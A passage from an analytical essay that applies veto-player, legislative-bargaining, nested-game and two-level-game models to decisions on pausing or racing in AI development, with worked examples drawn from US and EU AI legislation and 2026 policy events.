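A president at 20 cannot stop Congress from passing a law at 50 over a veto, but can prevent any stricter agreement with China by declining to negotiate one. A president at 80 could sign a law as strict as 72, but Congress writes the laws, and its median member wants only 50. This president would get a stricter policy from a treaty, despite the Senate's higher threshold, because the president writes the proposal.

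With a president at 20, no law can change a status quo between 34 and 60. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this kind of gridlock with family leave. Most legislators wanted a new law, but the president would have vetoed it, and the legislators whose votes were needed to override the veto preferred the status quo.

The president's position matters for every kind of agreement, but it is hard to determine. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A modeller might put Trump near 0 for general regulation and much higher for military uses, so no single number would describe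 his position on both. Public statements may also be bargaining positions. Past decisions are often better evidence, but a modeller who places an actor at 20 because it blocked a bill cannot then use the model to explain why the actor blocked that bill.

### What the president and agencies can do alone

Governments can agree on much without these approvals. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries would create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. None of these steps obviously requires a new American law. In November, the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, without waiting for Congress.

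An actor who meets a veto on one legal route will often try another. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign his opponents' ordinances, they passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A modeller therefore needs a separate list of veto players for each route, rather than one for the whole country.

Vetoes can give agencies more freedom. Suppose the three coalition parties have set a requirement of 40, and the agency in charge interprets the law so loosely that the requirement is in effect 25. The parties at 50 and 80 would want to correct this, but the party at 20 would block them, so the policy would have changed without any change to the text of the law. Lawmakers can try to prevent this by writing detailed procedures into the law, and the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that American agencies have less autonomy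 than British ones for this reason. Tsebelis replies that lawmakers who disagree may be able to agree only on a vague law, which again leaves the agency free.

Leaving an agreement may also require fewer approvals than joining it. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law, though the United States would then be in breach of its obligation to the other country. A treaty that was very hard to pass could therefore be easy to abandon. A pause written into an ordinary law would be safer from a change of president, because repealing it would take another law.

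### Evidence on vetoes and policy stability

Studies of inflation and budgets offer some support for the idea that vetoes preserve good and bad policies alike. Daniel Treisman compared 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that in federal countries, which tend to have more veto players, inflation stayed low if the country was rich and high if it was developing. Robert Franzese found a similar pattern in deficits. Among countries with many veto players, those with high debt, such as Italy, kept running high deficits, while those with low debt, such as Switzerland, kept their deficits low. Tsebelis treats both results as strong evidence for his theory. They fit it well, but rich federations differ from developing ones in many other ways.

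In an apparent counterexample, David Mayhew found that the US Congress passed about as many major laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis and Krehbiel both answer that the filibuster forces the parties to cooperate on major bills in either case. That is plausible, but both were explaining a result they already knew, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

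A much larger test, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017), covers about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. It uses election manifestos to measure the distance between the most extreme parties in each government, and controls for recessions, elections and how far each government differed from its predecessors. Across all governments, this distance had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

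Distance did have an effect in minimal winning cabinets, which need every one of their parties for a majority. In these cabinets, going from a very small distance to a very large one meant about 5.6 fewer reforms a year, or 32 percent of the overall average of 17.7. Other cabinets might be able to ignore one of their own parties or might need votes from the opposition, so the parties in government are a poor guide to who the veto players are. That makes the overall result less damaging to the theory, but it also means that the theory works best where the vetoes are easy to identify. Distinguishing between the types of cabinet improved the fit of the statistical model only slightly, from 0.302 to 0.313 on a scale from 0 to 1.

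The theory has less support from evidence on international agreements. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Bernhard Boockmann that found no support for its predictions in how 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 International Labour Organisation conventions. Labour conventions are very different from an agreement to pause AI development, but they are the closest case in this literature. The winset is therefore better for showing which approvals could stop an AI agreement than for estimating how likely the agreement is to pass.

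## Modelling how a majority for an AI law forms

A winset usually contains many policies that could each pass, so it does not determine which one will pass or who will vote for it. Modellers can predict both with models of legislative bargaining, which follow the steps of lawmaking. Somebody proposes a law, the others vote, and a failed proposal leads to another proposal or to a fallback. These models are most useful when a majority can pass a law while leaving some groups out.

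### Coalitions no larger than necessary

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians build coalitions just large enough to win. He assumed a fixed prize, so whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. Each unnecessary member takes a share of the prize without improving the chance of winning it.

Suppose three parties hold 45, 30 and 25 seats, and partners share the spoils in proportion to their seats. Any two parties together have a majority. The party with 30 seats would get 40 percent of the spoils in a coalition with the largest party, but 55 percent with the smallest. The smallest party also does better with the middle one, so these two govern and the largest party gets nothing.

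Riker also assumed that everyone knows how everyone else will vote. Leaders who are unsure how their own members will vote have reason to recruit a few spare votes. An AI law is also only partly a fixed prize, since safer technology benefits even people who voted against the law. Riker's principle best fits the parts of the law that can be divided, such as research money, data-centre subsidies and exemptions for particular companies.

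### What the proposer can keep

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled how the winners divide the prize, a question Riker's principle leaves open. Theirs became the most widely used model of legislative bargaining. Suppose three blocs, none of which has a majority, must divide a fund worth 1. A random draw picks one bloc to propose a division, and the blocs vote on it immediately, without amendments, a procedure called a closed rule. If the proposal fails, the fund loses a tenth of its value and a new draw picks the next proposer. The fraction left after each delay is the discount factor, δ, here 0.9.

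The solution takes five steps:

1. Before the draw, all three blocs have the same prospects. If the first proposal always passes and divides the whole fund, each bloc expects 1/3.
2. A bloc that helps to defeat a proposal faces the same game again with a smaller fund, which is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 to it.
3. Every bloc therefore accepts 0.3 or more and rejects anything less.
4. The proposer needs only one other vote. It offers 0.3 to one bloc, picked at random, offers nothing to the other, and keeps 0.7.
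5. This confirms the first step. Each bloc has an equal chance of getting 0.7, 0.3 or nothing, which averages 1/3, and the first proposal does pass.

With n members, one vote each and a discount factor of δ, the proposer keeps a share of 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n), which is 0.55 in a legislature of 101 when δ is about 0.9. A coalition partner accepts so little mainly because it might be left out of the next coalition. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, point out that the proposer in a three-member legislature would keep two thirds even without discounting (δ = 1). With δ at 0.5, it would keep five sixths.

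The result depends on the blocs ignoring the past. If they can punish one another for earlier proposals, many other outcomes become possible. The model also picks the proposer at random each round, whereas a real committee chair may keep the right to propose for years. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyses a proposer who keeps that right. When the members are dividing spoils and a law needs no more than a two-thirds majority, this proposer can get its favourite outcome within three rounds. It can do so even though the voters look ahead, unlike the members who gave one agency 98 of 100 units of computing power in three votes.

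### Amendments, unequal votes and vetoes

Under an open rule, another member can amend a proposal before the final vote. The proposer must therefore give its partner a large enough share to leave the proposal alone, which is more than the partner would need just to vote for it. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) uses a simplified version of the game, in which one of the other members is drawn at random and either endorses the proposal or replaces it. With three blocs and δ at 0.9, the paper's equations give the proposer 0.62 and its partner 0.38. Half the time, the draw picks the excluded bloc, which replaces the proposal. The resulting delays reduce the expected value of the fund from 1 to 0.91, so all three blocs would prefer a closed rule before anyone knows who will propose.

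Britz and Gersbach show that a member who wants to amend a proposal may still vote for it if the alternative is more delay, whereas Baron and Ferejohn had assumed that such a member would vote against it. In Britz and Gersbach's model, the proposer in a legislature of 51 very patient members therefore offers only 7 of the other 50 enough to endorse the draft, and agreement takes about six extra rounds. They suggest that a small, representative committee should bargain under an open rule and send its text to the full legislature for a yes-or-no vote.

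More votes do not always bring more power. If three blocs have 45, 45 and 9 votes, any two can form a majority, so the small bloc is as useful a partner as either large one. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli show that the proposer's and partner's shares stay the same. Even if the small bloc proposes only once in eleven rounds, its expected payoff is a third, because the large blocs choose it as their partner about nine times in ten.

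Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, find that a bloc able to replace two smaller ones in a coalition can usually expect twice the payoff of either. The smallest blocs sometimes get more than this ratio implies, because having the same chance to propose as larger blocs is worth a lot to a bloc with few votes.

A veto changes the division much more. If a law needs both a majority and the consent of one particular bloc, repeating the five steps with different expectations for that bloc gives the last two rows of the table.

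| Three blocs, δ = 0.9 | Proposer | Partner | Excluded bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rule, equal votes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Closed rule, votes of 45, 45 and 9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Open rule, equal votes | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Closed rule, proposer has a veto | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Closed rule, partner has a veto | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |

### Combining policy with spoils

Most laws both set a policy and hand out benefits. In *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, Volden and Wiseman (2007) let members divide a budget between local projects and something they all value, which could be a public laboratory for testing AI models. With three blocs and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the result depends on how much a bloc values money for its own projects compared with money for the laboratory.

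| Value of local money relative to laboratory money | Laboratory's share | Proposer's projects | One partner's projects | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 3 |
| Above 1.57 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2 |

Between 1.2 and 1.5, the laboratory gets more money even though the members care less about it. They have more to gain by rejecting the proposal and hoping to propose next, so the proposer has to offer them a better-funded laboratory. Above 1.57, buying one vote is cheaper, so the laboratory gets nothing. The three blocs together would still gain more from funding the laboratory at any value below 3.

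Spoils can also change the choice between racing and pausing. In the running example, suppose the rival is racing, and the state will race too unless a majority of its three factions votes to pause. A pause would leave the middle faction (C = 1.5) about 0.032 worse off and the most worried faction (C = 3) about 0.040 better off. Under a closed rule, the most worried faction can propose a pause together with a payment of 0.035 to the middle faction, and both will vote for it. The least worried faction (C = 0.5) would lose 0.080 from a pause, so if it could amend the proposal, it would offer the middle faction more to keep racing.

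Here the state pauses under one rule and races under the other, with the same factions and the same rival, whereas the median faction's preferences alone would predict racing under both. The result requires that factions can compensate each other with something they value comparably to winning the race, which may be difficult when the stakes are so high.

### The proposer's advantage in the laboratory

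In experiments, proposers do better than their partners, but by much less than the theory predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five students divide $25, with δ at 0.8. The theory predicts that under a closed rule the proposer keeps $17 and gives two partners $4 each. In the proposals that passed, proposers kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. Voters rejected every first-round share below $4 and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more, which suggests that they judged offers against an equal split.

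With more practice, the students played closer to the theory. In a second experiment, the groups played 25 times instead of 15, and a graduate student among them followed instructions to make increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three games, proposers were claiming $12.05 on average. They could have claimed more, because judging by how participants voted, a proposal to keep $15 and give two partners $5 each would have passed about 98 percent of the time. None of the ordinary participants tried it.

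The proposer's advantage is smaller in more complicated games. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested three-player games of different lengths. In one-round games, proposers who chose a single, weak partner offered to keep 77 percent on average at Caltech and 70 percent at the University of California, Irvine. In three-round games the figure was just over 50 percent, although in theory the first proposer can take everything if the players know who will propose next. With more rounds, players found it harder to tell who was in a weak position, and voters cared more about fairness.

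*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from all the majority-rule experiments on this model through 2018. Coalitions just large enough to win were the most common, and most groups agreed without delay. But players retaliated against those whose proposals had failed, which contradicts the model's assumption that players ignore the past. Legislators have more reason to remember past proposals than students in a one-afternoon experiment, because legislators expect to work together for years.

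Parties in real coalition governments also tend to receive ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, without the large bonus for the proposer that the theory predicts. Politicians have more experience and better advice than students, so they may not divide shares exactly as students do in the laboratory. A modeller can still treat 0.7 as an upper limit on the proposer's share in a three-bloc legislature, and should check whether a conclusion still holds if the proposer gets only half.

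### The moratorium on state AI laws

The 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI illustrates how to apply these models to a real bill, though the payoffs below are assumptions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters of a ten-year moratorium warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Republican leaders put the moratorium in a much larger tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025.

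The two issues were the tax bill and a moratorium on state AI regulation. The players were Republicans who wanted the moratorium, Republicans who wanted the tax bill but not the moratorium, and Democrats. Republican leaders were the proposers. The fallback was no bill, which left states free to regulate AI.

| Group | Bill with moratorium | Bill without moratorium | No bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for the moratorium | 12 | 10 | 0 |
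| Republicans against the moratorium | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Democrats | −13 | −10 | 0 |

House members could not vote on the moratorium separately. Republicans who disliked it had to choose between the whole bill, worth 7 to them, and no bill, worth 0, so the model predicts that they would accept it. In the Senate, the special procedure for budget bills let any senator propose removing the moratorium. There were 47 senators on the Democratic side, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Democrats might have voted to keep the moratorium if that would have defeated the whole bill, but the reluctant Republicans still preferred the bill with the moratorium to no bill. The model therefore predicts that the Senate would remove the moratorium and pass the rest.

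The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, a winning coalition about as small as Riker's theory predicts. Shortly before the Senate voted, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with more exemptions, but Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50. Under an open rule, winning over one opponent may not be enough, because others can still amend the text.

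The model does not explain the margin of 99 to 1, because it predicts that Republicans who wanted the moratorium would vote to keep it. Once they were sure to lose, however, they had little to gain by defending an unpopular measure. In the House, some members may have voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, rather than weighing the moratorium against the tax cuts. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted against the bill if she had.

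A fairer test is to apply the same payoffs to a case they were not designed to fit. In late 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, where members would again have had no separate vote on it. The model predicts that the measure would pass, but the leaders dropped it before the final text appeared. The model tre

ats the leaders as a single proposer, but in practice several committee leaders have to agree on the text before anyone votes. A better model would include them as veto players.

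### Later bills on pre-emption, superintelligence and chips

A federal law pre-empts state laws when it overrides them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft offered audits of leading AI companies twice a year, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked. The draft would also extend a law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

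House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In a bargaining model, a group that does well without a deal demands larger concessions for its vote. Democrats who like the existing state laws keep them if no bill passes, so audits alone may not be enough to win their support.

That fallback is in dispute, because the federal government has also tried to override state laws without Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the courts rejected that argument, supporters of state laws would lose less by accepting a federal bill and should demand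 fewer concessions for their support. A modeller could represent this legal uncertainty as a probability that state laws survive without a deal.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a new federal department, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress.

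A narrower bill gives potential partners fewer reasons to object but leaves less to trade. More importantly, chairs and party leaders largely control which bills reach a vote, so a bill's sponsor, who can be any member, is not a proposer in the sense of these models. Before estimating how many members would support Casar's ban, the modeller should therefore ask what those leaders would gain by scheduling a vote on it.

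Supporters of tighter chip controls have done the opposite and attached them to the annual defence bill, which Congress is very likely to pass. The plan to add three export-control measures to the bill dates from at least July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. By October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

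Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed before they could join the defence package. One measure would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A member who rejects the package also rejects the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. If the member values the defence bill at 10 and the chip controls at −3, the member will still vote yes.

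Getting the measures into the package is the hard part. Scott's position resembled that of the partner with a veto, who receives 0.66 even when another bloc proposes. The model therefore predicts that a chair in this position can obtain concessions before agreeing. A modeller could check this by comparing the measures before and after Scott's approval and looking for favours elsewhere in the package.

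### Bargaining over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the Council of member-state governments and the European Parliament could each amend it, and both had to approve the final text. The Commission therefore had much less power than a proposer under a closed rule, which bars amendments. Its original draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The final Act has them because the Council and Parliament later raised the subject.

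The Council is not a single actor either. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. A minority in the Council can block a law if it has at least four states representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. These three had nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state. Counting them as three votes of 27 would badly understate their influence. The compromise reached that December kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for the models that pose the greatest risk.

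Negotiators for the three institutions settled the text in small meetings, and then the Parliament and the Council each voted on the result. Britz and Gersbach recommend a similar procedure, with open bargaining in a small group followed by a yes-or-no vote. A modeller can first work out which texts each institution's negotiators could accept, and then which of those would win both final votes. Political scientists have compared bargaining models on many past EU decisions, so there is more evidence for testing such a model than for testing a model of Congress.

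When the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, the fallback if negotiations failed was the existing law, whereas in 2021 it had been no AI Act at all. The Commission wanted to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to take effect in August 2026. Without an agreement by then, the rules would apply as written, so the deadline put more pressure on those who wanted a delay than on those who were content with the law.

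## Linking the race to other games its players are in

A president who decides whether to pause AI development also has elections to win and a party to hold together. Models of vetoes and bargaining cover only the decision about the pause, so a leader who acts with another contest in mind will seem to be making a mistake. Tsebelis (1990), in *Nested Games and Rationality*, the opening chapter of his book *Nested Games*, argues that the observer is usually the one who is mistaken, because the actor is playing several connected games, which he calls arenas, and the observer has looked at only one.

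Tsebelis separates two ways this can happen. In games in multiple arenas, a move that does badly in one arena is the best choice overall because of what it brings in another. In what he calls institutional design, the actor changes the rules and so gains an option the observer did not know existed. He gives a full mathematical treatment only of multiple arenas, because rule changes involve political invention, which is hard to predict.

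Tsebelis considers it possible in principle, but not in practice, to solve one giant game that includes every actor in every arena. He instead keeps the game in one arena and adjusts its payoffs for what happens in the others, which takes only school algebra. But the people in the other arenas are then no longer players in the model, so voters, for example, become a number added to the government's payoff.

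A nested game still treats the government as a single actor. Alexopoulos (2005), in *Γιώργος Τσεμπελής, Εμφωλευμένα παίγνια*, a review of the book's Greek edition, notes that Tsebelis does not explain in the book how individual preferences become those of a party or state. Tsebelis addressed that later with his theory of veto players. A nested game therefore suits a government that acts as one but cares about more than the race.

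### The Finnish presidential election of 1956

In 1956 a 300-member electoral college chose Finland's president. The Communists favoured Urho Kekkonen of the Agrarian party, but in Tsebelis's account 42 of their 56 members voted first for the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they intensely disliked. Fagerholm got 114 votes, Kekkonen 102 and the conservative incumbent, J. K. Paasikivi, 84, so Paasikivi dropped out. Kekkonen then beat Fagerholm by 151 votes to 149. If the Communists had all voted for Kekkonen from the start, he would have faced Paasikivi in the last round and lost.

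The Communists were looking ahead within one arena. The Socialists' behaviour is harder to explain. They preferred Paasikivi to Kekkonen and could have let Paasikivi win by withdrawing Fagerholm, but they kept Fagerholm in. Tsebelis argues that they did so because their leaders would have had to justify withdrawing a successful candidate to the party's activists and voters. The Communists had no candidate of their own to abandon, and their party demanded obedience once it had decided.

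Tsebelis describes these payoffs in words, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that each party values the better of its two possible presidents at 1 and the worse at 0, and that voting tactically lowers the Socialist leaders' payoff inside their party by 1.5 and the Communist leaders' by 0.1.

| Choice | Resulting president | Payoff from the presidency | Payoff inside the party | Total |
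|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists withdraw Fagerholm | Paasikivi | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Socialists keep Fagerholm | Kekkonen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communists first vote for Fagerholm | Kekkonen | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Communists vote only for Kekkonen | Paasikivi | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation works as long as the internal cost is above 1 for the Socialists and below 1 for the Communists. Tsebelis infers the Socialists' cost from their situation and offers no separate evidence that their activists would have rebelled. The case therefore shows how a second arena can explain a puzzling choice, but does not prove that it explains the Socialists' choice.

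### When an election rewards or punishes racing

In the running example, a government with C = 1.5 gets 0.50 if both sides pause and 0.42 if it races against a rival that has paused. If racing also helps it at the next election, and that help is worth more than 0.08, racing becomes the better choice even against a paused rival. It was already the better choice against a racing one.

| Electoral effect of racing | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
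|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Pause if at least 30 percent sure the rival will |
| Gain of 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.24 | Pause if at least 67 percent sure the rival will |
| Gain of 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.30 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Penalty of 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If both governments expect a gain of 0.10, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.30 each, although a joint pause would give them 0.50 each. Above a gain of 0.30, the dilemma disappears because each government prefers a joint race to a joint pause. A gain too small to change the game can still prevent a pause, since a gain of 0.04 more than doubles how confident each government must be that the other will pause.

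An election in one country can determine whether both countries race. If only one government has an electoral gain of 0.10 from racing, it races, and its rival does best to race too. If only one faces an electoral penalty of 0.04 for racing, it pauses, and a rival with C = 1.5 and no election does best to pause as well. The penalty can be smaller than the gain because, without the penalty, racing against a racing rival is only 0.03 better than pausing.

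The electoral effect may also depend on the rival, since voters who want to stay ahead of China might reward racing only while China races. If each government gains 0.10 from racing only when the other races too, the game is still a stag hunt, but each would need to be about 64 percent sure that the other will pause before pausing itself. The modeller therefore needs to know whether voters would reward racing against a rival that had stopped, which a poll on whether the country should beat China does not measure.

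A gain of 0.08 is also larger than it looks, because it is measured relative to the value of winning the race safely. If a leader values winning the next election half as much as winning the race safely, racing has to raise the chance of winning the election by about 15 percentage points to produce that gain. If the leader values the election only a tenth as much, racing has to raise the chance by 76 points, which no single issue could plausibly do. Elections matter more when C is close to the cooperation threshold. With C at 0.8, just above the threshold, a gain of 0.005 is enough.

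Governments in the dilemma could try to change the rules. Tsebelis contrasts parliaments, which debate in public and face regular elections, with courts, whose rules keep such pressures out. Suppose each government can hand the decision to a body that has C = 1.5 but faces no voters. If both do so, the game is a stag hunt again and they can reach the joint pause. If only one does, the other keeps racing, the independent body races in reply, and the government that delegated gets 0.20 instead of 0.30 because it no longer earns credit with voters. Each government should therefore delegate only if it expects the other to do the same, so the choice of rules is also a stag hunt.

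Tsebelis would call this an efficient institution, meaning one that benefits all or nearly all the actors. He calls an institution redistributive if it helps one coalition at another's expense. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was closer to redistributive, since it would have kept states that wanted to regulate AI from doing so.

### The American response to the slowdown calls of September 2026

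In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). Donald Trump rejected it on 13 September, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A day later he said he was not downplaying the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

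In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, and thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

The midterm elections were seven weeks away. Trump was not on the ballot, but his party's control of Congress was at stake, so he may have had an electoral motive. None of these reports, however, shows that he refused in order to win votes, or that refusing would have won any. The refusal fits the model if the electoral gain is assumed to be large enough, but that fit is not evidence that the gain existed.

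The refusal is also easy to explain without an election. Trump's stated reason was the need to stay ahead of China, and a government with C = 1.5 will race if it thinks its rival is less than 30 percent likely to pause. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But the US government's choice depends on what it believes about China. They also expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that thinks this way will race because it sees little risk of catastrophe.

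| Explanation for racing | What should make the government willing to pause |
|---|---|
| It expects China to race | Good evidence that China will pause |
| It sees little risk of catastrophe | An accident or discovery that changes its estimate |
| Racing wins votes | The end of the electoral reward, together with good evidence that China will pause |

Evidence on public opinion does not favour the electoral explanation. Most Americans want superintelligence to wait, which suggests that racing would, if anything, lose votes. But voters can hold that opinion and still choose a candidate for other reasons, in which case racing would lose none. The midterm results don't show how much racing affects the vote either, since voters were judging the parties on many issues at once.

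### Guarding against invented arenas

An analyst can explain away almost any failed prediction by adding another arena. If polls show that voters dislike racing, the analyst can say that the president was thinking of donors, the stock market or a place in history. Garekar reports that Trump's allies dismissed the chief executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving. The second charge similarly assumes that the companies stood to gain in another arena.

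Tsebelis invites this objection by claiming too much. He argues that, if actors are rational and well informed, nested games are the only explanation for choices that look suboptimal. He sets mistakes aside because actors who notice a mistake will presumably correct it. That assumption is reasonable for parties that fight an election every few years, but a government may have to decide only once whether to race to superintelligence, so it could have no chance to learn from a mistake.

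The remedy is to measure the second payoff independently, before observing the choice it is supposed to explain. For elections, researchers could show voters pairs of hypothetical candidates who differ at random on a slowdown and on other issues, and estimate how many votes each position wins. They would still need evidence of how much the leader values winning, perhaps from what the leader has given up for electoral reasons before. If the measured gain were 0.02, a government with C = 1.5 would have to be about 48 percent sure that its rival will pause, instead of 30 percent. The election could then explain a refusal to pause only if the government was between 30 and 48 percent sure. If it was more confident than that, the refusal would need another explanation.

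Tsebelis's work on French elections comes close to this standard. French parliamentary elections have two rounds, and parties in the same coalition are supposed to unite behind the stronger partner in the second. Sometimes they do not, even when this hands the seat to the other side. *Nested Games* (1988), an article he published before the book, predicts how well partners cooperate from the relative size of the two coalitions and of the partners within each. Anyone can calculate these sizes from the first-round votes, before the second round. In the 1978 election, all the parties behaved as he predicted.

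Tsebelis also found that parties behaved differently when voters could see what they were doing, but he explained this after discovering it, so this finding is weaker evidence for the theory. His vote totals also cannot show who switched. If some Communists stayed at home and as many people who had not voted before turned out for the Socialist, the totals would look like a perfect transfer.

Other arenas are much harder to measure. In 1975 Labour activists in Newham North-East rejected their MP, the cabinet minister Reginald Prentice, as their next candidate, according to Krimpedia's *Nested Games*. Tsebelis argues that activists sometimes remove a moderate MP, even at the risk of losing the seat, to build a reputation for toughness that will deter other MPs from moderation. That is plausible, but no published count measures reputation, and an analyst may be tempted to infer it from the revolts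 it is meant to explain.

A defender of nested games can reply that institutions limit which arenas an analyst may add. Elected leaders have to deal with voters and usually with a party, so the analyst is not inventing those arenas. The analyst can also list the people able to remove a leader before looking at what the leader does, and add no one afterwards. Donors would then enter the model only if they were on the original list.

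The defender can also fairly point out that the single-actor baseline has the same weakness, since an analyst who sees a government race can always conclude that its C must be below 0.76. A government with C = 0.5 and no election to win makes the same choices as one with C = 1.5 and an electoral gain of 0.10, so both numbers need independent evidence. Adding a second arena means measuring one more number, which is worthwhile only if the electoral gain changes while C stays the same, as it might between stages of the electoral calendar.

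The best comparison is therefore of the same government before and after an election. Tsebelis compares each French party only with itself under different conditions, because an extra seat may be worth more to one party than to another. Comparing Washington with Beijing raises the same problem. A government will probably not stop racing right after the vote, since racing remains the best reply to a racing rival, but it should become more willing to respond to an offer of mutual restraint.

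About two weeks after the midterms, Trump was still rejecting global AI rules. This is some evidence against the idea that the midterms explained his refusal in September, although he may have doubted that China would keep its side of a bargain. An analyst might answer that the 2028 presidential campaign had already replaced the midterms as the reason, but could use this as evidence only if they had included that campaign in their analysis in September.

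## Adding domestic approval to negotiations between rivals

Two-level games include voters and legislators as players who can reject a deal their leader has made, unlike nested games, where they are not players. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes a national leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and one with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. The leaders first negotiate a text. Ratifiers in each country then accept or reject it, and they cannot amend it without reopening the talks.

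Putnam counts anyone whose cooperation the agreement needs as a ratifier, even without a formal vote. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. The ratifiers of an AI agreement could include the US Senate and a company that has to let inspectors into its data centres.

A deal can take effect only if it lies in both countries' winsets; otherwise, the status quo of no agreement continues. A small winset makes an overlap less likely, but it can also help the negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that a worse offer would never pass at home. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator gains leverage from constraints at home, which political scientists call the Schelling conjecture. He also warned that a constrained negotiator might demand more than the other side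 could concede.

### Bargaining over an inspection regime

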